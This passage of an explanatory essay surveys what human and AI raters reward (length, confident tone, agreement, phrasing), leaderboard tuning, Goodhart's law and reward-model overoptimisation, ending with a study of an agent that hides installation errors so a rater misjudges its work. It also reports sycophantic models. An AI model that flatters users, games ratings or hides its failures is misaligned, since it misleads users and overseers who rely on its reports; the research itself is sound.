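The fine-tuned passages are a partial test. Pangram flagged only 3% of them as AI-written, and the trained readers now preferred the AI passages by a modest margin, so they had no fixed preference for human writing that held up in a blind test. They also agreed with each other more than before, with a kappa of 0.67 for quality. Since they preferred the human passage in many pairs and the AI passage in many others, their agreement can't have come only from detecting AI writing. They seem to have applied a shared standard to both.

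The evidence that trained readers preferred the fine-tuned AI is weaker than the evidence that they disliked the earlier AI. Because there were few readers, their true preference could be anywhere from about 52% to 63%, and the study tested only 30 passages from the fine-tuned AI. The second part of the study also differed from the first in more than fine-tuning, because it used fewer authors and one model instead of three.

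The judges' shared standard may also be a narrow one. They and the people who wrote the human passages had studied in similar programmes, so Bourdieu would have expected the judges to recognise and reward the taste of their own circle. But they also liked the work of a fine-tuned model that had learned its style from the author's books rather than from a writing programme.

All three AI models are now obsolete, so their failure when given only instructions is weak evidence of what current models can do. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a later *New York Times* quiz, from March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI. These readers were self-selected, and the overall percentage doesn't show what trained readers thought. No one has yet tested whether trained readers would still reject a newer model's unassisted prose.

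A page is also a small sample of a book. Hume thought that florid writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome, and nobody in the study read long enough for that to happen.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their own expertise. Some also began to judge prose less by its quality and more by the process and intention behind it. This could be a reasonable view of what literature is for, even if they adopted it only after learning which passages they had preferred. A reader may value a memoir partly because its author lived through what it describes, and judges in a blind comparison cannot take that into account.

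### What each group looks for

The two groups gave different reasons for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a passage was easier to follow. When a passage moved them, they tended to say so without explaining how. Trained readers wrote more about the narrator's voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure, and whether such techniques served the meaning.

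People can be wrong about why they chose something, as Nisbett and Wilson's students were. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) inferred readers' criteria from their choices. They combined five earlier studies, with 1,471 human and AI stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a model to predict from these features which of two stories the reader had rated higher. They then grouped readers by the features that most affected the predictions.

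The participants fell into two groups, one mostly of general readers and the other mostly of critics and professional writers, although the grouping used no information about their backgrounds. Literature students were in both. The first group gave more weight to vocabulary, sentence complexity and ease of reading, while the second gave more weight to variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional variation. Both gave similar weight to how predictable the wording was, a rough measure of originality.

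The general readers and the critics never read the same stories, which makes the comparison less reliable. In one study, business students compared film synopses by average writers with synopses by a small AI model, and preferred the AI's 58% of the time. In another, experts compared stories from the *New Yorker* with AI imitations, and preferred the imitations only 2% of the time. Much of that difference must come from the quality of the human writers. The feature weights have a similar problem, because a feature that hardly varies within a set of stories can't help predict which ones a reader will prefer. The reasons Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected are valuable here because both kinds of reader judged passages from the same experiment.

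Marco and colleagues suggest that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. Their results are consistent with that view, but also with one group noticing more than the other. They cite Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's 2024 finding that ordinary readers preferred AI poems even to Shakespeare's. Some of those readers may have understood Shakespeare and liked him less, while others may have found him hard to follow and taken the difficulty for a fault. Both kinds of reader would vote the same way, but only the second would be likely to change their minds after a good lesson on the sonnets.

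## What do people reward when they rate AI answers?

General readers in the prose experiments mostly said they chose passages that flowed and were easy to follow. People who rate chatbot answers have a harder job, because an answer can also be false, and checking a fact takes longer than noticing style. Raters can't fully explain their choices, but researchers can measure how chosen answers differ from rejected ones. The best-studied features are length, confidence and agreement with the user.

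### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often the longer answer was the preferred one in three collections of preference data, where chance would give 50%. The rate was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared long answers to open questions. It was 59.6% on a technical question-and-answer site, where users' upvotes decided which answer counted as preferred, and 63.1% in a collection where a model had deliberately written better and worse replies.

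The human raters favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model trained on their choices favoured them much more. Across eight answers to the same WebGPT question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average. Training averages out raters' random errors but not a preference they share, and length is easy for a model to detect. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models' predictions were uncertain for most pairs, and that their confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer even when those predictions were wrong. The WebGPT reward model predicted the human choice 61.5% of the time, only about six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer.

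The researchers then trained a language model with a reward based only on length. On WebGPT questions, its answers beat those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training on the reward model. However, AI models standing in for people judged the answers, and these models may also be biased towards longer answers. Length alone wasn't enough to win. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, it won only 48% of the time, although it was longer on average than the answers of the model trained for length. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained model from padding its answers, so it added description instead.

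A longer answer can also be better because it includes something the shorter one left out. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive, which is roughly how a sensible reader would rate them.

### Confidence

Hosking and colleagues were mainly interested in tone. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and uncertainly. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers for overall quality. Another marked specific errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. This is the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

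| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of the three tones, the assertive answers had the most errors and the cautious answers had the fewest, but the crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones.

The researchers' column covers no more than about 60 answers for each tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, so they weren't neutral judges. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the crowdworkers missed most of the errors even in ordinary answers, and those errors are the kind that people can confirm with a search engine. A confident tone seems to have made the crowdworkers less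 inclined to check for errors.

The overall ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded. Squaring that gives 0.46, which would suggest that tone accounted for nearly half the variation in quality ratings. This is almost certainly too high for ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately widened the range of tones and the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Refusals sound hesitant, but raters were right to mark them down because they are also useless.

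Asking about errors separately doesn't fully solve the problem. To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. Crowdworkers were more likely to mark an answer as factually wrong when it was paired with the wrong question, although its facts were the same. This is another example of the halo effect, in which one fault in an answer makes people judge its other qualities more harshly.

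### Agreement

*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear instead of the truth or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether raters encourage it. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between AI answers released by the AI company Anthropic. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those features.

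With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so a truthful answer that agrees with the user does best. The two features conflict only when the user is wrong.

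The behaviour isn't confined to the assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are long out of date. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites later research on seven families of models. When users stated a wrong belief, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%. Human ratings are only one possible cause of this agreement.

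*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a weaker preference for validating answers than the early work might suggest. It examined ratings in HH-RLHF and two other collections, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often came where agreeing was appropriate. If a user says that the Earth orbits the Sun, a rater who prefers the answer that agrees is rewarding merit.

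Experiments give better evidence than old records because researchers can vary the flattery while keeping the situation the same. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and her colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people. One used written scenarios, and in the other people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. The researchers varied whether each participant got advice that took their side.

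In both experiments, people who got the flattering advice rated it as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. An exploratory analysis suggests this may be because the flattering answers were much less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes another experiment in which people trusted sycophantic models more and also thought them less biased.

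Willingness to apologise isn't a perfect measure of good advice, since some of these people may have been in the right. Cheng and her colleagues also measured people's intentions, not how the friendships turned out. Still, the result is close to Plato's contest between the doctor and the cook. The advice is partly a credence good, because someone who never hears the other side of a quarrel is unlikely to discover that the chatbot left it out.

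### A leaderboard of blind votes

The best-known public ranking of chatbots depends on ratings like these. LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, or says that they tied or were both bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote. It then fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, with one score for each model, and stretches the scale:

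P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B))/400))

Here R is a model's rating. A model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of its contests. With a lead of 10 points it should win a little over 51%, so models ranked next to each other near the top of the table can be almost impossible to tell apart in use.

Hiding the names stops voters from favouring a famous company, but they can still see when one answer is longer or has more headings. In August 2024 Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who worked on the site, introduced *style control*, which adds four terms to the formula for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Fitting these terms together with the models' ratings estimates how well each model would do if its answers looked like its opponent's.

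Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was about 0.25, which means that an answer one standard deviation longer, relative to its rival, would win about 56% of the time if everything else were equal. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading large ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena later made the adjusted ranking its default.

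Style control treats all length alike, so a model that writes more because it explains more loses credit for the extra explanation. It also can't adjust for anything it doesn't count, such as a confident tone or praise for the user's question. Agreement may be a small problem here, since *From Preference Data to Personalization* included Chatbot Arena votes among those it examined.

In April 2025 Meta announced its model Llama 4 Maverick with an LMArena score of 1417, which ranked second on the leaderboard. The score came from an experimental version that differed from the one Meta released to the public. The experimental version's answers tended to be long, eager and full of emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. The public version ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it.

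Style control had moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so its advantage must have come mostly from something other than length and formatting, perhaps its tone or real differences in quality. The episode shows that a company can greatly improve a model's ranking by tuning it for votes. It doesn't prove that the voters were wrong, because nobody measured the merit of the two versions on the same questions.

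*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, argued that the site's rules made such tuning easier for large companies. It reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the release of Llama 4. Anyone who tests many variants and publishes the best one benefits from luck. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by sampling error, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which could help them train for the questions its visitors ask.

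LMArena replied that several of the numbers were wrong, and that companies can't simply report their best test result because it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. It also objected to treating the variants as equally good. The best of 27 variants may score highest because it is a better model, just as basketball's best three-point shooter scores above average because he is better at shooting.

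That is a fair answer to the objection that the variant won by luck, and fresh votes after release should remove most of the remaining luck. The larger problem is that if the variant really is the best of the 27 at winning votes, the company has selected for appeal, and more votes will confirm the choice.

### A habit that raters may have taught

Developers have known about length and headings for years, and both are easy to count, but raters may also reward smaller habits of style. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phrase "rather than" became about seven times as common between 2019 and 2026 in papers on natural language processing, the field that works on language models. By 2026 it appeared roughly once per thousand words. When the researchers had GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, write papers from real titles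 and abstracts, it used the phrase in every paper, at about twice that rate.

Two of the researchers read a thousand uses without knowing which period each came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses. They rarely agreed on which uses were annoying. Since a 2026 paper contains about eight uses, they estimated that roughly half of 2026 papers would annoy each of them at least once. Both had expected to dislike the newer papers more, but they couldn't apply that expectation to individual uses.

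Zamaraeva and colleagues then looked for the habit's source in preference data. In two datasets with human raters, answers containing "rather than" had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of winning of answers of equal length without it, which means they would beat an otherwise equal answer about 58% and 55% of the time. GPT-4 showed no preference for the phrase, and GPT-4o showed a slight one (1.09 times the odds). Answers with the phrase may differ in other ways that people like, so the researchers also took 424 sentences from papers and replaced each "rather than" clause with another clause of the same length. Four reward models gave the original sentence the higher score about 70% of the time.

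They argue that telling readers what one does not mean looks careful in a single reply. A rater comparing two replies rewards it once and never sees it used for the eighth time in the same document. Hume made much the same complaint about florid writing.

This is still a conjecture, and part of the evidence goes against it. Tülu 3 8B, an open model that the researchers could examine at successive stages of its training, used the phrase no more often after preference training than before. The researchers suggest that the habit comes from commercial models' preference data, which outsiders can't inspect.

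### When the rater is a model

Many preference labels now come from AI models. Two of the collections that Zamaraeva and colleagues used contain about 331,000 pairs rated by GPT-4 or GPT-4o, while the two with human raters contain about 29,000. Using AI raters reduces some biases and worsens others.

In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and other researchers behind Chatbot Arena compared model raters with human ones. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other (81%). But it often changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which developers can correct by asking twice, once in each order. The researchers also lengthened some answers by repeating the items of a list in different words. GPT-4 rated the longer version higher in about 9% of cases, and two weaker models did so in 91%. Later work also reports that model raters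 tend to favour their own writing.

Model raters were less biased than people about the phrase "rather than". They could in principle be less biased about flattery too, since a model has no personal dispute and no feelings to protect. But a model that learned to agree with users may also learn to rate agreement highly, and these studies don't show which effect is stronger.

A different worry is that models reward qualities people don't care about. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from the question sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and compared each answer's votes with those of other answers to the same question. They then asked four AI models to rank sets of real answers. The models' rankings barely predicted the users' votes, with average correlations between −0.13 and 0.18. When asked to write answers that would get more votes, models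 added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. The answers users had voted for were more emotional and more memorably written than the others, and had slightly less explicit reasoning.

Votes on a website measure engagement, and an angry anecdote can get more votes than a sound explanation. On a medical question, a judge who prefers evidence may judge merit better than the crowd does, so a model rater that disagrees with the votes has not necessarily failed.

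People's preferences also changed with the task. Zhang and colleagues showed 100 people pairs of answers, one from an AI and one real answer from the sites, and asked which one they would like or endorse. They preferred the AI's answer in 60.4% of pairs, even though they judged it the more human-looking one in only 6.7%. People who compare two answers side by side seem to reward thoroughness more than people who scroll past them.

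Raters don't seem to reward answers for sounding human. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built scores that, given one human and one AI answer, could almost always identify the human one. They applied them to HH-RLHF, WebGPT and a collection of Reddit answers. Among answers of similar length, the scores predicted people's preferences at chance or worse. This may not be a fault in the raters, since someone with a tax question may want an answer more patient and complete than most people would bother to write.

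### How much do these features explain?

The estimates are surprisingly alike, although they come from different raters, questions and years:

| Feature of one answer | How often it wins |
|---|---|
| Longer, in WebGPT | 56% |
| Longer by one standard deviation, on LMArena | 56% |
| Any one of Sharma and colleagues' 23 features | at most about 56% |
| Contains "rather than", in two human-rated collections | 55% and 58% |

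If a rule predicts a fraction p of people's choices correctly, and each side wins half the time, the correlation between rule and choice is 2p − 1. The square of that correlation is the share of the variation in choices that the rule accounts for. Picking the longer WebGPT answer correctly predicts people's choices 55.7% of the time, so the correlation is 0.114 and the rule accounts for about 1.3% of the variation.

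All 23 of Sharma and colleagues' features predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs they hadn't been fitted to, which is about 18% by the same calculation. Truthfulness is one of those features, so this 18% isn't all bias. A large reward model trained on the same kind of data did only slightly better, at about 72%. Most of what remains is therefore hard to predict, and probably includes differences in taste, carelessness, and qualities that neither method could detect.

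Ratings partly reflect merit. When Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong question, raters scored them below the other answer in more than 97% of cases. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores more than any other fault, and factual errors also lowered them, but much less. People reliably notice when an answer is off topic or unhelpful, but they are much worse at noticing when it is confidently wrong.

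A bias that explains 1% of one person's choices can still decide which good answer wins when a site pools many votes. Suppose two answers are equally good and each voter has a 56% chance of choosing the longer one. A majority of 101 independent voters will then pick the longer answer about 89% of the time.

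## What happens to merit when a system is optimised for an imperfect rating?

Training a model on ratings goes further than pooling votes, because it also changes which answers there are to rate. Economists call the resulting problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England. At a 1975 conference in Sydney, he discussed central banks that had set targets for the money supply and then seen the statistical relationships they relied on break down. He said this fitted "Goodhart's law", that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a recollection reposted in *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

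Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, which Lambert's *Over Optimization* traces to Keith Hoskin in 1996: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong as a general rule, because some measures remain useful as targets while others become worthless, depending on why the rating and merit differ.

### Choosing the best of a hundred

Suppose a model writes a hundred answers to a question and a rater keeps the one with the highest rating, where

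rating = merit + appeal

Here appeal means only what wins approval without adding merit, such as a confident tone. Merit and appeal each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are independent, so knowing an answer's appeal doesn't help predict its merit.

The highest of a hundred draws from this bell curve averages 2.51, so a rater who could see merit directly would pick an answer with that expected merit. Ratings combine merit and appeal, so they vary more than merit alone. Their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, which makes the expected top rating 3.55. Merit and appeal vary equally, so on average each supplies half of the winner's rating, and the winner's expected merit is 1.77.

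Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for bell curves. With both averages at 0, an answer with rating r has an expected merit of

r × (variance of merit) / (variance of merit + variance of appeal)

Choosing by rating therefore captures a fraction of the possible gain equal to the correlation between rating and merit, which is 0.71 in this example. If the correlation were 0.18, as it is between Amazon stars and laboratory tests, the top-rated item of a hundred would have an expected merit of only 0.45.

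Someone who takes the ratings at face value will think the top-rated answer is twice as good as it is. It is still the right one to choose, and having more answers to choose from still helps, since the winner's expected merit rises from 1.09 with ten answers to 2.29 with a thousand. This kind of error makes selection wasteful and disappointing, but it can't cause overoptimisation, where what people wanted stops rising or starts to fall.

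### Making things to please the rater

The rater in that example chose among finished answers. A producer who knows how people rate things can change what he makes. Suppose he has 10 units of effort, and each unit makes one unit of merit or one unit of appeal. Raters value both, but appeal is easier to notice:

rating = 0.6 × merit + 1.0 × appeal

| Merit | Appeal | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6 |
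| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

The producer puts all his effort into appeal, even though raters also give credit for merit. Raising that credit from 0.6 to 0.9 would not change this, because a unit of effort would still add more to the rating if it went into appeal.

Anyone who had checked the rating beforehand might well have approved it. If merit and appeal varied independently and equally among products made before people cared about ratings, the rating's correlation with merit would be 0.51. That is much higher than the correlation for Amazon's stars, and the rating would be quite useful for choosing among those products. But we can't tell from a correlation among existing products what will happen once producers aim at the rating.

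The all-or-nothing result depends on every unit of effort achieving as much as the last. If merit and appeal each equal the square root of the effort put into them, the producer still puts about 2.6 of his 10 units into merit. This gives a merit of 1.63, compared with 2.24 if he had ignored the ratings and divided his effort equally.

Employers face the same problem when they set pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, ask why firms often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and employees who would respond strongly to incentives. Their answer is that most jobs involve several tasks. If a school pays teachers by exam results, teachers have a reason to neglect whatever the exam leaves out. Weaker incentives, or none, can then produce better work overall.

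A language model can face similar trade-offs, even though it doesn't get tired. For example, an answer can't both admit that the evidence is weak and sound certain. When merit and appeal don't compete, as with the simulated backflip, training on approval can raise both. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model resembles a weaker incentive, since it preserves some of the model's behaviour from before it was rated.

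### When a few errors are enormous

In the first example, very large errors almost never happened. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 produces a value above 4 only about three times in 100,000. Other quantities, such as financial losses, have *heavy tails*, meaning extreme values are much more common.

Suppose merit still follows the bell curve, but the error in the rating is heavy-tailed. The chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1, so it exceeds 10 in one answer out of 100, and 100 in one answer out of 10,000. The table shows the expected merit of the answers when only the highest-rated are kept. The middle column uses the bell-curve error from the first example.

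| Share of answers kept | Merit, bell-curve error | Merit, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| 39% | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 17% | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 0.21 |
| 0.01% | 2.80 | 0.02 |

Mild selection raises merit with either kind of error. With the heavy-tailed error, strong selection loses almost all of that gain. The answers in the bottom row have ratings above 100, which no plausible amount of merit could produce. Those ratings come from enormous errors, so the answers have about as much merit as a random sample.

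Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that expected merit returns to its starting level as the required rating rises without limit, if these conditions hold:

- Merit and error are independent, and merit has a finite average.
- The error is *subexponential*. For a very large x, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed x as one error is. In other words, a huge total nearly always comes from one huge error.
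- Merit has a sufficiently lighter tail than error. For some power p greater than 1, t^p × P(merit > t) / P(error > t) shrinks to zero as t grows.

Suppose instead that the error's tail thins out fast enough, as a bell curve's does. If merit is also independent of the error and has no upper limit, expected merit rises without limit.

Penalising drift from the starting model doesn't rule out the bad outcome. Kwa and his colleagues prove that when the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are models with arbitrarily high average rewards that are almost identical to the starting model. Such a model behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally gives an answer with an extremely high score. The proof shows only that these models exist, and ordinary training might never find them.

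Current reward models may not have tails this heavy. In two open models that researchers examined, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for strings of text that would get extremely high scores from one of the models, and found only small gains from very improbable strings. However, they couldn't search every possible string, and they measured the scores rather than the errors in them. People rating on a five-star scale can't make errors this large, because they can't be wrong by more than four stars. A reward model's score usually has no such limit, though a developer could impose one.

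Light-tailed errors aren't enough for safety if they depend on merit. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, raters score very good and very bad answers perfectly, but their scores for mediocre answers (merit between −1 and 1) have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Although the ratings are right on average at every level of merit, an answer rated 8 is almost certainly a mediocre one that was overrated, because answers with a merit of 8 are much rarer than mediocre answers with errors that large. They say that expected merit goes to 0 as selection becomes stricter. By their own assumptions it should go to 1, the top of the mediocre range, but in either case it stops improving.

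### Measuring the rise and fall

To measure the effect, researchers need to optimise a language model hard against a reward model and keep checking the results against the real target. Checking with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a substitute. They treated the scores of a large reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human choices, as the truth and called it the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against each one, and recorded how the gold model scored its answers.

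They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. For each answer that the new model gives, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to give it than the starting model was. KL is the average of these logarithms over the new model's answers. It is 0 if the two models behave identically. If the new model gives only answers that made up 1% of the starting model's output, in their original proportions, KL is log 100, or about 4.6 (all logarithms here are natural). For best-of-n it is

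log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 3.6 for the best of 100 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

With d as the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

- Best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The starting model's score is 0. The values of a and b depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Roughly, a describes how much early optimisation helps, and b describes how quickly the benefit wears off.

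Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b), and returns to 0 at twice that distance. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, reached by choosing the best of about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, the gain is a third smaller than at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the score returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance.

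Gao and his colleagues chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at the start. But the researchers settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Penalising drift, like stopping early, limited how far the model moved but did not improve its score at a given distance. This last result may depend on the experimental settings.

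The first example can't explain the fall, because with independent bell-curve errors the gold score would always rise with the small model's score. Gao and his colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and training will eventually produce answers that are far too long.

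### Errors of the model and errors of people

These curves show how a small reward model departs from a larger "gold" model. They don't measure any difference between the gold model and merit, which Gao and his colleagues call the main limitation of their work. The researchers give the robot hand as an example of what their set-up can't capture. If human raters overrate confident answers, a gold model trained on their choices will probably do so too. Training against a small model that copied it perfectly would show no overoptimisation, but could still fill answers with confident mistakes. Merit may peak before the gold score does, because the gold score measures predicted approval.

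One of the paper's sample questions is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small reward model gave the highest score to the correct one, "A sponge". Among 30,000, it gave the highest score to a sentence about potholes that let in water and damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored the pothole answer slightly above the sponge (0.55 to 0.48). This is only one example, but it shows that the gold model, which the experiment treated as the "truth", could be wrong about a question with a known answer.

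Later tests have extended the curves but have the same limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used as a proxy for true quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the rise and fall occurs with more than one training method. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the fall.

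Lambert describes an experiment by Yuntao Bai and colleagues that relied more directly on human judgements. They split a set of preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements in the language model's score on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. This comparison can detect the quirks of a particular reward model, but not biases that appear in both halves of the data.

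The most recent of these studies asks how much preference data a given amount of optimisation needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, K is the KL allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit, and it risks overoptimisation.

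They then varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, so more data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

The pattern held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. Such noise resembles raters' lapses of attention more than a shared liking for confident answers. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work.

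Fresh ratings have a similar limit. Gao and his colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times during optimisation would add b × d × log k to the final gold score, assuming a and b stay the same and the distances can be summed. But if the fresh ratings come from the same raters looking at the same screen, they correct only the reward model's errors in predicting those raters' judgements.

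### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the rater's errors and leave out the reward model's. They assume unlimited preference data and a rater who reasons sensibly from what he can see. He forms a belief about what happened and prefers whichever behaviour he expects to be worth more. Training on his choices then produces the behaviour that looks best to him.

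A rater overestimates a behaviour when it looks better than it is, and underestimates it when it looks worse. Lang and his colleagues compare the behaviour that training produces with the behaviour that is truly best, and define two ways it can go wrong:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the behaviour looks better to the rater than the truly best one does, and he overestimates it more on average.
- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates the behaviour less on average, but it is worth less than the truly best one.

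They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, and what looks best differs from what is best, the trained behaviour must show at least one of these. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, so the robot hand hovering in front of the ball would count as deceptive inflation.

Their simplest example is a software agent that has to install graphics drivers and then a package called CUDA. The agent can skip CUDA, try to install it normally, or try to install it with error messages hidden. The rater sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, he can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

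Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it is worth 0, and a visible failure is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −6, slightly worse because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. An attempt succeeds half the time. When the rater sees no mention of CUDA, he thinks a hidden failure is as likely as a skip, so he values the response at −3, the average of 0 and −6.

| What the agent does | True average value | How it looks to the rater |
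|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −3 |
| Installs, showing errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs, hiding errors | 0 | 1.5 |

Training produces a system that hides errors because hiding them looks best to the rater, even though showing them is best. The rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3, and half the attempts fail, so his average overestimate is 1.5. These values are only an illustration, but they reproduce the average errors that Lang and his colleagues report for this example. The rater is already quite suspicious, but hiding errors would stop looking better only if he thought that an attempt with no visible error had more than a five-in-six chance of having failed.

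More suspicion can cause the opposite problem, called overjustification. Suppose the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, and installation now succeeds only one time in ten. The agent should skip CUDA, but the rater would take an honest skip for a cover-up and value it at −5.4. A normal attempt is worth −3.9 on average, which looks better to the rater, so training produces an agent that keeps attempting an installation that will probably fail.

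Lang and his colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next. If he spends the whole hour detailing the old work, the adviser learns more about it, but they have wasted the meeting.

A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves could avoid both errors. If he knew that this agent always hides its failures, he would no longer mistake its silence for success. But in the model, his beliefs stay fixed while training changes the agent. Real raters might learn how the agent behaves, or they might reason worse than the idealised rater. We can't tell which from the theory alone, but researchers have also run experiments with real people.

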